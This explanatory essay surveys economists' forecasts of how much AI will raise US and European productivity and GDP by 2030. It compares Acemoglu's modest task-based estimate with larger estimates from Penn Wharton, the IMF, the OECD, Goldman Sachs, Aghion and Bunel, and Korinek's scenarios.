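# AI and productivity by 2030: forecasts of modest, substantial and transformative change

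## What "modest", "substantial" and "transformative" mean in numbers

Economists have argued since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 about how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) found forecasts of the extra growth over a decade ranging from 0.1% to 30% a year. The argument centres on large language models, programs that learn from very large quantities of text and then write text or computer code on request. Many economists class them as a general-purpose technology, one that most industries end up using, like electricity or the computer, and that brings its full benefits only once firms reorganise around it.

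At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems carry out long assignments with little supervision, including programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved famous mathematical conjectures and write most of the code at the companies that develop them. Forecasting growth also requires guessing how many firms will use these systems, for how much of their work, and how much they will save.

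### Output, productivity and the residual

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. US GDP now exceeds $30 trillion, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. GDP grows when people work more hours or produce more per hour, and output per hour worked is called labour productivity. Since 1947, US GDP has grown by an average of about 3% a year and productivity by about 2%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) puts productivity growth over the last decade at 1.8% a year.

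An hour of work can yield more simply because the worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) strips that out. It is the part of output growth left over after counting additional labour and additional capital, each weighted by its share of national income:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in labour) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

The MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu notes in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that some commentators use "productivity" to mean output per worker, while others mean total factor productivity (TFP). The two measures can differ widely for the same economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios. In the mildest, US GDP at the start of 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been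 without AI, and the capital stock is 2.3% larger. Employment hardly changes, so output per worker is also about 1.6% higher. Capital earns about 40% of income, so the additional capital accounts for 0.4 × 2.3, or roughly 0.9 percentage points of the GDP gain. TFP accounts for the remaining 0.7 points, less than half the rise in output per worker.

GDP also differs from welfare. The money for additional machines comes out of consumption, so a rise in GDP that depends on more investment overstates how much better off people are. In one admittedly speculative calculation by Acemoglu, AI appears to raise GDP by 2% but lower welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption, because part of the new spending goes to harmful activity such as addictive social media and the arms race between hackers and security firms. GDP can also understate the gains because, as Korinek and colleagues point out,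 it largely excludes what people do with AI at home.

### Richer once, or growing faster for good

A level effect makes an economy richer once, after which growth returns to its old rate, while a growth effect raises the growth rate permanently, usually because invention speeds up. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model brief, forecasts almost entirely a level effect. In this forecast, AI's yearly contribution to productivity growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new places to use it. AI raises output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, but permanently adds less than 0.04 percentage points to the growth rate.

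*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a 2023 projection by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek in which AI both raises output by 18% over ten years and permanently adds one percentage point to the growth rate. Under this projection, output nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a 33% rise in the official baseline they used.

Growth in 2030 cannot be used to distinguish a level effect from a lasting increase in the growth rate, because a level effect that takes a decade to arrive also raises growth throughout that decade. The difference would show only in later years, when growth would either fall back or stay higher.

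### What "by 2030" can mean

A forecast of AI's effect "by 2030" may refer to the level of output in 2030, the growth rate in that year, or an average over a decade that includes it. Arnon publishes enough detail to convert between them. In Arnon's forecast, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. Linear interpolation gives about 0.05 for 2026, 0.12 for 2028 and 0.15 for 2029. The six yearly additions sum to 0.6, so output in 2030 is about 0.6% higher. Over the ten years to 2035, the gain is 1.5%, an average of 0.15 points a year.

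The choice between final-year growth and the average over the period matters little for a forecast this small, but it can change the whole impression a large one gives. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows 15.4% over the twelve months to 2030, against 2.0% without AI, a difference of more than 13 points. Yet GDP at that date is only 32% above the no-AI path, a gap that a steady addition of about 7 points a year would also have produced over four years. Almost all of the divergence in their scenarios comes after 2027.

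Some forecasts have no fixed dates. The best-known, by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, is that AI would raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year over ten years "following widespread business adoption" (quoted by Cunningham). If the ten years begin only once half of all firms use the technology, the forecast could be right even if productivity growth is still ordinary in 2030.

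### What a few points a year add up to

Without AI, a $30 trillion economy growing by 2% a year would produce $32.5 trillion after four years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports 2% as the typical medium-run growth forecast for the United States. The table shows what happens if AI adds the same amount to growth in each of those four years.

| Extra growth, percentage points a year | Output after four years | Cumulative gain over the path without AI |
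|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | $32.6 trillion | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | $33.1 trillion | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | $34.4 trillion | 6.0% |
| 13 | $52.5 trillion | 62% |

In money, the top row is worth about $90 billion a year by the end and the bottom row about $20 trillion. (The bottom row is harsher than any scenario described so far, since it keeps up for four years a pace that the extreme scenario reaches only at the end.)

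Modest gains add less than about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth by 2030. Anthropic compares a gain of this size to that from the internet, which was real but hard to see in macroeconomic data. Even half a point would matter if it lasted. In a Congressional Budget Office projection cited in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), raising productivity growth half a point above the baseline makes the ratio of US debt to GDP about 40% lower than in the baseline by 2052.

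A substantial boost adds roughly one to three and a half percentage points to annual growth. The upper end comes from the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which GDP grows by 5.4% in the year to 2030, compared with 4.7% in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom. Some plausible outcomes fall between modest and substantial. For example, productivity growth of 2.5% a year, which Axios describes as a big step up but not unprecedented, would be 0.7 points above the last decade's rate.

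All these additions are relative to an economy without AI, which nobody can observe. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* points out that US output per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that neither electricity nor the computer shifted the trend. One reading is that each new technology kept growth going as the gains from older ones ran out. AI could do the same, adding half a percentage point while measured growth stays at 2%.

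### Definitions of "transformative"

The term "transformative" entered the AI debate through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition sets a very high bar and gives no way to measure whether AI has met it. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, later conceded that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions then in use, one of which asks only for "radical changes to welfare, wealth or power", and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous.

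*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as a rise of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the world's total output. At that rate, the world economy doubles in under three years. Even doubling output in a decade takes growth of about 7% a year, some five percentage points above the American norm. Japan kept up that pace after the Second World War, but it was catching up with richer countries and could copy what they already knew.

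Other definitions of "transformative" depend on how much work AI can do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, reserves the term for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects as transformative in their extreme scenario, where it performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth in that scenario is about half of Davidson's threshold, so it counts as transformative by their standard but not by his. Because the definitions differ, transformative change is best defined broadly, as growth or a machine share of work beyond anything an advanced economy has seen.

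Work can change a great deal while GDP barely changes. Suppose machines take over the whole software industry, which makes up about 2% of the economy, and do its work at no cost. If the rest of the economy gets no more productive, GDP rises by a factor of at most 1/0.98, or about 2%, even though every programmer's job has changed or gone. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* makes this calculation and gives a ceiling of about 42% if cognitive work makes up 30% of GDP and machines do all of it. Its author doubts that AI could displace workers on a large scale for long without raising output, since the costs of AI keep falling and somebody would put the savings to use. That seems right for the economy as a whole, but a single occupation can shrink quickly with no visible effect on GDP.

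### "Nontrivial but modest"

Acemoglu used "modest" to describe his estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.064 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of work that AI can profitably affect in that time by the average cost saving on it. An earlier draft gave 0.71% and 0.07 points, and both versions circulate. Allowing for the additional investment that AI would attract, he estimates that GDP would rise by 0.93% to 1.16%, or by up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation.

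One per cent of US output is about $300 billion a year, which is why Acemoglu calls the gain "nontrivial". The US economy ordinarily grows by that much in six months, but his forecast spreads it over ten years. He calls the gain "modest" relative to other forecasts. MIT Sloan quotes him contrasting it with both the revolutionary changes that some people predict and the "less hyperbolic but still substantial improvements" that Goldman Sachs and the consultancy McKinsey forecast. His estimate has hardly changed since. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he expects TFP to rise by about 0.55% over the next decade and GDP by 1% or 1.5%.

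### The forecasts side by side

Cunningham collected fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. They come from banks, consultants, academics, staff of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the research group Epoch AI, and contributors to the work of the European Central Bank (ECB). The table lists the forecasts from smallest to largest. A dash means that he gives no horizon.

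| Author | Date | Extra growth, points a year | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | 0.07 | ten years |
| McKinsey Global Institute | June 2023 | 0.1–0.6 | – |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | September 2025 | 0.15 | to 2035 |
| Misch and colleagues (IMF), Europe | April 2025 | 0.2 | five years |
| Tytell | July 2024 | 0.2–0.9 | – |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief (OECD) | December 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | ten years |
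| Bergeaud and colleagues (ECB), euro area | March 2025 | 0.29 | ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | June 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | 0.68–1.3 | ten years |
| Briggs and Kodnani (Goldman Sachs) | March 2023 | 1.5 | ten years after widespread adoption |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (BIS) | May 2024 | 2.5 | ten years |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | 2.8 | first ten years |
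| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | 18 | full automation within twenty years |
| Erdil and colleagues (Epoch AI) | March 2025 | 30 | by 2035 |

Half of the fourteen forecasts lie wholly below one percentage point a year. The column mixes measures, though, which widens the range. Acemoglu's 0.07 is for TFP, as is the OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6, which the same study converts to 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. The BIS economists assumed that productivity growth would rise by 1.5 points, the same as Goldman Sachs; the 2.5 in the table is the effect on GDP once investment responds. The 18 and 30 at the bottom are total growth rates, so the addition from AI is a few points smaller. The 30 is also a model's output under its default settings, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, says he does not personally expect the US economy to average 30% growth over the next ten years.

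## The case for modest gains: counting the tasks AI can do cheaply

Most of the low forecasts use Acemoglu's method, which multiplies the share of work that AI can profitably affect by the average cost saving on that work. Economists at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the IMF and elsewhere have since applied the method with their own numbers, and one of their totals is about ten times his.

### From one task to the whole economy

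The method rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Think of the economy as a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer's query or wiring a house. Each task has a price and an output, and GDP is the sum of price times output over the whole list:

GDP = Σ (price of task × output of task)

Suppose a new technology lets the same workers and machines produce slightly more of some tasks. At existing prices, GDP rises by the value of the additional output. Dividing that by GDP gives a percentage:

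growth in TFP = Σ (task's share of GDP × percentage gain in productivity on that task)

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy gains 0.2%. This gain counts as total factor productivity because the amounts of labour and capital have not changed.

Cheaper bookkeeping would also move workers into other jobs and change other prices. The formula ignores both effects, and Hulten's theorem shows why this is acceptable when the change is small. In a competitive economy, wages and prices have already drawn workers and machines to roughly where they are worth most, so moving a few of them elsewhere adds almost nothing to output. The proof also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

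The approximation introduces little error for changes as small as those Acemoglu considers. If tasks substitute for one another as weakly as he assumes elsewhere in the paper, an exact calculation gives a gain of 0.69%, where his formula gives 0.66%. The formula would be unreliable for a technology that made a third of all work nearly free, because it uses today's spending shares, and spending would shift a great deal between tasks.

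Automation and augmentation enter the formula in the same way. The formula counts only the saving, whether AI writes a letter outright or helps a clerk write it faster.

### Where the four inputs came from

Acemoglu splits each half of the product in two. The share of GDP affected is the share of work exposed to AI times the fraction of that work on which using AI would pay. The cost saving is the saving on labour times labour's share of costs. With the published numbers:

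0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

Out of every $100 of GDP, $20 goes to work exposed to AI, including $4.60 for work where using AI would be profitable within the decade. AI cuts that $4.60 by about 66 cents.

Nearly all of the difference from the earlier draft's 0.71% comes from a lower figure for labour's share of costs. The draft used 0.57, close to the economy-wide average. In the published version, Acemoglu gave more weight to industries where exposed tasks are common, which lowered the share to 0.535.

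The 20% comes from a study by Eloundou and three colleagues that first circulated in 2023. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, to rate 19,265 tasks from a US catalogue of occupations by how much of each task AI could do. The ratings covered both existing language models and software that developers might build on them. Acemoglu kept the tasks that scored above one half and weighted them by the wages employers paid for them in 2019–22.

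The 23% figure is the weakest of the four. It comes from a 2024 MIT working paper by Svanberg and colleagues, who studied only computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They estimated that businesses could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to it. Acemoglu applied this figure to all work exposed to AI, including writing, programming and customer service. He admits that this is "not an innocuous step" and says that he had no other source.

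The figure is probably too low for language models. A business usually has to set up a vision system for each job, with its own cameras and labelled pictures, and a small firm does too little of that job to justify the expense. A single language model serves millions of users, who can try it on almost anything. Cheaper technology would raise the share even for vision. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that it would reach up to 30% if costs fall by 10% a year, and around 80% if deployment costs turn out to be much lower.

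But firms may not use AI everywhere it would be profitable. Acemoglu notes that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and that small and medium-sized firms do much of the work exposed to it. He also expects firms to spend years reorganising before they see the full saving. His calculation accounts for neither limited adoption nor this delay, which is partly why he calls 0.66% an upper bound.

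The 27% saving on labour is the average result of two experiments published in 2023. Noy and Zhang gave office professionals short writing assignments, such as press releases, and those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer-service agents at one company and found that an AI assistant sped up their work by 14%. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which Peng and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 56% faster. He thought the assignment was too narrow and too similar to the assistant's training data to represent other work. Including it would raise the ten-year gain to 0.89%.

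In all three experiments, participants still had to complete the task themselves with an assistant's help, so the results could not measure what an employer saves when AI does the whole job. Because the strongest systems can now do whole assignments alone, this input is probably out of date, at least as a measure of what is possible. Acemoglu does have a reason for not assuming much larger savings. Industrial robots do replace workers, but according to the expert reports he cites, they save only about 30% of labour costs.

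### Tasks that are easy or hard to learn

The lower published figure, 0.53%, comes from an argument about which tasks the experiments covered. Acemoglu calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. His examples include boiling an egg, checking the identity of someone locked out of an account, and writing a standard piece of code.

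Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard for an AI system to learn because many past events and rare conditions could be responsible, and there is no large, well-kept record of which diagnoses were right. The system therefore has to learn by imitating doctors, and without a measure of success it has no good way to identify the best ones. Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor, which leaves little room for savings.

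A task can be "easy" in this sense and still be hard for people. Acemoglu counts predicting how a protein folds as partly easy and partly hard, because it involves no simple rule but researchers can observe the correct answer. With enough computing power, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made better predictions than they could. Mathematics looks similar, because a computer can check a proof, and AI systems have since proved famous conjectures. These successes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about how well AI can diagnose a cough, where nobody can check the answer as clearly.

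To apply the distinction, Acemoglu and a research assistant sorted the verbs in the task descriptions by hand. "Compute" and "transcribe" went into the easy group, "advise" and "diagnose" into the hard one. They did the same for 332 broader activities and a sample of 500 tasks, then trained a statistical model to sort all 4,089 exposed tasks. About 73% came out as easy, weighted by wages. For the hard ones he assumed a labour saving of 7%, half of what the customer-service experiment found. After conversion to total costs:

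0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053

In this calculation, easy tasks affected by AI make up 3.3% of GDP and hard ones 1.3%. He says the 7% saving on hard tasks is a guess, but the result hardly depends on it. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the total would still be about 0.48%.

The sorting of tasks as easy or hard is more doubtful. The model put the probability that interviewing credit-card applicants is an easy task at less than 10%. Yet a 2025 study by Jabarian and Henkel, which Arnon lists among his evidence, found that when an AI voice agent conducted job interviews, 17% more applicants started work and retention rose by 18%. Hiring differs from lending, but both depend on judging a stranger from a conversation, and "hire" is one of the verbs on Acemoglu's hard list.

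According to Shenk, Korinek rejects the division altogether and sees difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI able to do harder tasks as developers add computing power and data. If he is right, the forecast would change mainly through the 20% figure. The easy and hard groups divide only the work that GPT-4 already rated as exposed, which leaves out much of nursing, teaching and skilled manual work. Shenk suggests watching wages, and says Acemoglu's division still holds if copywriters' pay falls while pay for nurses and tradespeople does not.

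### The same formula at Penn Wharton and the IMF

Arnon estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035, keeping the 23% but putting exposed work at 40% of GDP. That is twice Acemoglu's figure, although both start from the same ratings.

The difference comes from how Acemoglu and Arnon read a scoring scheme. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do: none, up to half, 50–90%, 90–99%, or all of it. They gave the categories evenly spaced scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu treated these scores as percentages and dropped the middle category, because he counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Arnon counts that category at 70%, the midpoint of its range, and raises the next one from 75% to 95%.

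Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better. Using the raw scores as weights, with no cut-off, gives 38%, almost the same as his 40%. This correction alone would double Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.3%.

Exposure varies widely by occupation. Arnon puts it at 76% of tasks in office and administrative jobs and 68% in business and finance, but 9% in construction and under 3% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. Exposure is highest around the 80th percentile of earnings, where AI could do about half the work, and lower among the best-paid, who include executives, athletes and medical specialists.

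Arnon also assumes that the saving on labour starts at about 25%, the average of seven studies, and grows to 40% over the coming decades as the technology improves. He assumes that firms will adopt AI at a pace based on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each used by 40–50% of workers at the end of its first decade. This pace limits the near-term gain, so most of the eventual 3.7% comes after 2035.

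*Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, an IMF working paper by Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), applies the calculation to 31 European countries. With Acemoglu's figures for exposure, profitability and savings, the gain is nearly 0.8%, slightly more than in the United States because of the mix of industries. The paper's preferred scenario gives 1.1%. It uses a broader measure of exposure, also from Eloundou and colleagues, but a lower profitable share (18% on average). The share is lower because European wages are lower, so replacing or speeding up a worker saves less.

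The same reasoning implies that rich countries gain most. Luxembourg, with high wages and a large financial sector, gains about 2% in the preferred scenario, more than four times as much as Romania. Misch and colleagues also built 44 scenarios by combining different published measures of exposure with different adoption rates. Across these, Norway's gain ranges from near zero to 5.1%, so the choice of inputs matters more than the differences between most countries. They also estimate that job licensing, data-privacy law and the EU's AI Act could together remove over 30% of Europe's gain. That estimate depends on an illustrative assumption that regulation halves AI's usefulness wherever it applies.

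Misch and colleagues spread their 1.1% over five years, while Acemoglu spreads his total over ten. They reason that AI's abilities and the share of work where using it is profitable are both likely to change over a longer period, while the formula holds them fixed. The formula doesn't specify a time period. Acemoglu reads the 23% as the share that firms can profitably automate within ten years, while Arnon reads it as the share that they will eventually automate. Spreading Acemoglu's total over five years would raise the annual gain from 0.064 to 0.13 percentage points, with no change in what AI can do.

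In November 2025, the IMF economists Misch, Park and colleagues repeated their 1.1% estimate in *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*. They argued that the gains depend on a deeper single market and on regulation that adapts as the technology changes.

Acemoglu's formula multiplies its inputs, so it is easy to see how much each would have to change before the gains were no longer modest. The table keeps his formula and ten-year horizon and changes only the inputs named.

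| Inputs | TFP gain after ten years (cumulative) | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.66% | 0.06 |
| 40% of work exposed | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| 80% of exposed work profitable | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| Both of these | 4.6% | 0.45 |
| Both, and a labour saving of 50% | 8.6% | 0.82 |

Neither the scoring correction nor a far higher profitable share lifts TFP growth by half a point a year, even when combined. Labour productivity would rise by more, perhaps 0.8 points a year in the fourth row, if investment responds as Acemoglu's simplest calculation assumes. To get a substantial boost in TFP from this formula, AI has to save much more on each task than the assistants of 2023 did. (The approximation is also getting rougher by the last row.)

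### What the formula leaves out

The multiplication leaves out work and products that do not exist yet. Acemoglu lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity: automating tasks, helping workers with tasks they still do, improving machines that already do a job, and creating new tasks. He counts only the first two. He excludes the third because language models affect different work from earlier robots and software. He also leaves out faster scientific research because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely to matter within ten years.

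*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this choice. It argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but drops the most important channels at the outset.

The objection is partly fair, because "no more than 0.66%" is an upper bound only on the channels he counts, and he does not estimate the others.

Acemoglu's estimate only partly accounts for future AI. The ratings behind the exposure figure allowed for software that developers had yet to build, but he assumes that cost savings stay for ten years at the level workers achieved with the tools of 2023. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low estimates consider only the capabilities of recent models such as GPT-4, which is true of the cost savings but slightly too strong for the exposure figure.

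Acemoglu leaves out new tasks and products, though he accepts that they mattered a great deal for electricity and the internet. He gives three reasons: they are hard to measure, the technology industry is focused instead on automation and making money from personal data, and the better uses may need new institutions and policies. He thinks much larger gains are available from AI that gives skilled workers reliable information, for example an electrician facing an unfamiliar fault or a teacher whose pupils are stuck on different parts of a course. He doubts that companies will build it without a change of direction. He was still making this case in February 2026, when he warned on the podcast Me, Myself, and AI that current incentives favour automation, according to the summary of the episode, *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026).

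This is a judgement about where companies will spend their money, so it could go out of date much faster than a claim about the technology's limits. The measurement problem is a reason to give no estimate rather than to expect a small gain.

Acemoglu bases his estimate of a 0.72% welfare loss from harmful new products on an experiment with college students by Bursztyn and colleagues. Users of TikTok and Instagram would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using them while others did, but would also pay $19 a month to have everyone in their network, including themselves, leave. Acemoglu takes this to mean that every $53 of revenue comes with $19 of net harm, a ratio of 0.36, and applies that ratio to activities worth 2% of GDP.

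The 2% figure is shaky because most of it is the revenue of Alphabet and Meta, which he compares with US GDP even though the companies earn it worldwide. It also includes advertising on Google searches, much of which he concedes may do no harm. The calculation is weak evidence of how often AI will raise GDP at the expense of welfare, and he does not subtract the loss from his forecast.

### Acemoglu's view in 2026

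In April 2026 Acemoglu said that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years, contradicting the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In May he told MIT Technology Review that his view had not changed much, and pointed out that studies had yet to show a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs, according to Digital Today. His interviewer, O’Donnell (2026), observed in *Nobel prize-winning economist remains skeptical of AI claims* that this measured view had not caught on and that talk of a jobs apocalypse was everywhere.

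A month later, in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Acemoglu gave a figure of 0.55%, almost exactly the 2024 estimate with hard tasks included. Over the same two years, developers had several times replaced the AI models on which that estimate's inputs were based. In the May interview, he did name AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, among the developments most likely to decide how AI affects the economy. Agents are directly relevant to the saving per task, the input with the most room to rise.

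## The case for a boost the size of electricity or the computer

Economists at Goldman Sachs, the OECD and elsewhere expect AI to raise productivity about as much as electricity or the computer did. Most of their estimates are between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points a year over a decade, roughly eight to twenty times Acemoglu's figure. Some of these economists compare AI directly with earlier technologies, while others put larger inputs into Acemoglu's formula.

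### What earlier booms added

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, measured how much labour productivity growth rose during two past booms. In Europe, it rose from 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–32, as factories electrified. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–95 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, as computers and the internet spread. If AI matches these booms, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth.

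In both cases, growth later fell below its rate before the boost, to 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in the United States. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to end too, once the whole economy has adopted it, so they forecast a higher level of productivity rather than permanently faster growth.

In their comparison, Aghion and Bunel credit each technology with the whole change between two periods. They leave out 1914–20 to avoid the effects of the First World War and the rebuilding after it, but Europe was still rebuilding for much of the 1920s. Their timing is also generous. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. They count AI's thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which puts the gains in the next few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release would put them in the 2050s.

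Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated which work tasks AI could do, and from this forecast a boost to productivity growth of just under 1.5 percentage points a year, about the size of the boosts that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. By Cunningham's account, they judged AI able to help with 13 of 39 kinds of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They expected AI to replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks (7% of US employment) and to assist workers in another 63%. Their forecast implies productivity about 15% higher after ten years. They concluded from past technologies that a boom starts about twenty years after the breakthrough, which for ChatGPT would be 2042.

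Computers were already adding to growth before their boom, which complicates the comparison further. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that information technology contributed 1 to 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth in the 1990s boom. Yet growth rose by only 0.8 points. Martin Baily and three co-authors raise the same problem for AI in a paper for the American Economic Association conference session *AI and Productivity* (2026). Past innovations in computing, including machine learning, are already part of the trend, so generative AI has to contribute more than they did for growth to rise. Baily and his co-authors see signs that generative AI will spread and improve as the electric dynamo did, and that it will speed up research, but they think it is too early for confident conclusions.

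Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, think AI already shows up in US productivity figures. They calculate that software and software research supplied half of the 2% average growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. Projecting recent investment forward, they told the American Economic Association that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. But most of the 2017–2024 period came before ChatGPT, and much of the software had nothing to do with AI. The calculation shows that a technology of this kind can add a point a year, but it is weaker evidence that language models will.

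### Larger inputs in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel also ran Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068, or 6.8% over ten years

This calculation gives 0.68 points of TFP growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result. It counts 60% of work as exposed, based on a study that rated the abilities jobs require instead of their tasks. It raises the share of exposed work that is profitable to automate from 23% to 50% because computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year. The 40% saving in labor costs includes the programming experiment that Acemoglu left out. It also uses the gain of about 25% that customer-service agents reached after three months with their AI assistant, where Acemoglu used 14%.

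In the long run, labour productivity usually rises by about one and a half times as much as TFP, so a TFP gain of 0.68 points implies a labour productivity gain of about 1.0, in the middle of the range from the historical comparison. This agreement is weak support because the formula can produce almost any figure in the debate. The inputs Aghion and Bunel consider plausible give TFP gains from 0.07 to 1.24 points. Their 60% is the input most open to challenge. The task ratings Acemoglu used give about 40% when read as their designers defined them, which would lower the TFP gain from 0.68 to 0.46.

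They leave out the possibility that AI will speed up research, which would add to growth for longer. They also worry that the large technology companies, which already control much of the data and computing power, will keep out newcomers. In their view, the dominance of such companies helps explain why the computer boom faded after 2005.

Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek needed only two numbers in 2023. Cognitive work makes up about 60% of the economy, measured by wages, and they supposed that AI would make the people who do it 30% more productive:

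0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18%

Spread over ten years, this is about 1.7 points a year, not counting the lasting increase in growth that the paper adds for faster innovation. The calculation leaves out cost and adoption, and it assumes that everyone who does cognitive work gets the full 30% gain by the end of the decade. If only half of them do, the total gain is 9%. The paper introduces the numbers with "for instance", and they are little more than an illustration. The BIS economists based their 1.5-point forecast on this paper and Goldman Sachs's, so it is not independent support for either.

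### Industry by industry: the OECD's model

These calculations treat the economy as one long list of tasks. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth*, worked out a gain for each industry and then asked how the industries affect one another. The first step is a multiplication:

industry's gain = 30% × share of its tasks exposed × share of firms using AI

In Filippucci and colleagues' main scenarios, after ten years either 23% of firms use AI, matching the early spread of electricity, or 40% do, matching that of computers and the internet. With 40% adoption, productivity rises 9.6% over the decade in an industry where AI can speed up 80% of tasks, which is the top of the range for finance and software. It rises 0.7% with 23% adoption in an industry where AI can speed up 10% of tasks, the bottom of the range for farming and construction.

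The 30% is close to Acemoglu's 27%, but he applies his figure only to labour costs. The OECD economists apply theirs to all costs, because someone who finishes a job sooner also frees the computer and the office. This choice alone raises the result by about three-quarters.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief consider 30% cautious, partly because researchers have mixed two measures, time saved and output per hour. If a task takes 40% less time, a worker can do 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 times as many, so output per hour rises by 67%. Their *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* converts the results of seven experiments to output per hour and finds an average gain of 57%, or 41% without the programming studies.

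The second step is to trace savings from suppliers to their customers. Suppose banks sell households $20 of services and buy $5 of legal work to provide them. Banks and law firms together add $20 to GDP. If both become 10% more productive, the economy gains $2.50, which is more than 10% of that $20. The banks get 10% more out of everything they use, including the lawyers' work, which is worth $2. The law firms' improvement adds another 50 cents.

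For the United States, Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. They later extended the model to the rest of the G7 and added a faster adoption scenario, modelled on the spread of mobile phones, in which about 60% of US firms use AI in their core business by 2034. Labour productivity growth then rises by 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the United States and Britain, and by 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The industries that gain most, such as finance, software and professional services, make up about a quarter of the US economy but only about 15% of Japan's or Italy's.

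The OECD economists have raised their US estimate over time. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of 0.3 to 0.7 points for TFP. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, May 2026), the top of the range was 0.9, 50% higher than in 2024. The 2026 paper still assumed a 30% gain per task, so the increase comes from other inputs, probably faster adoption.

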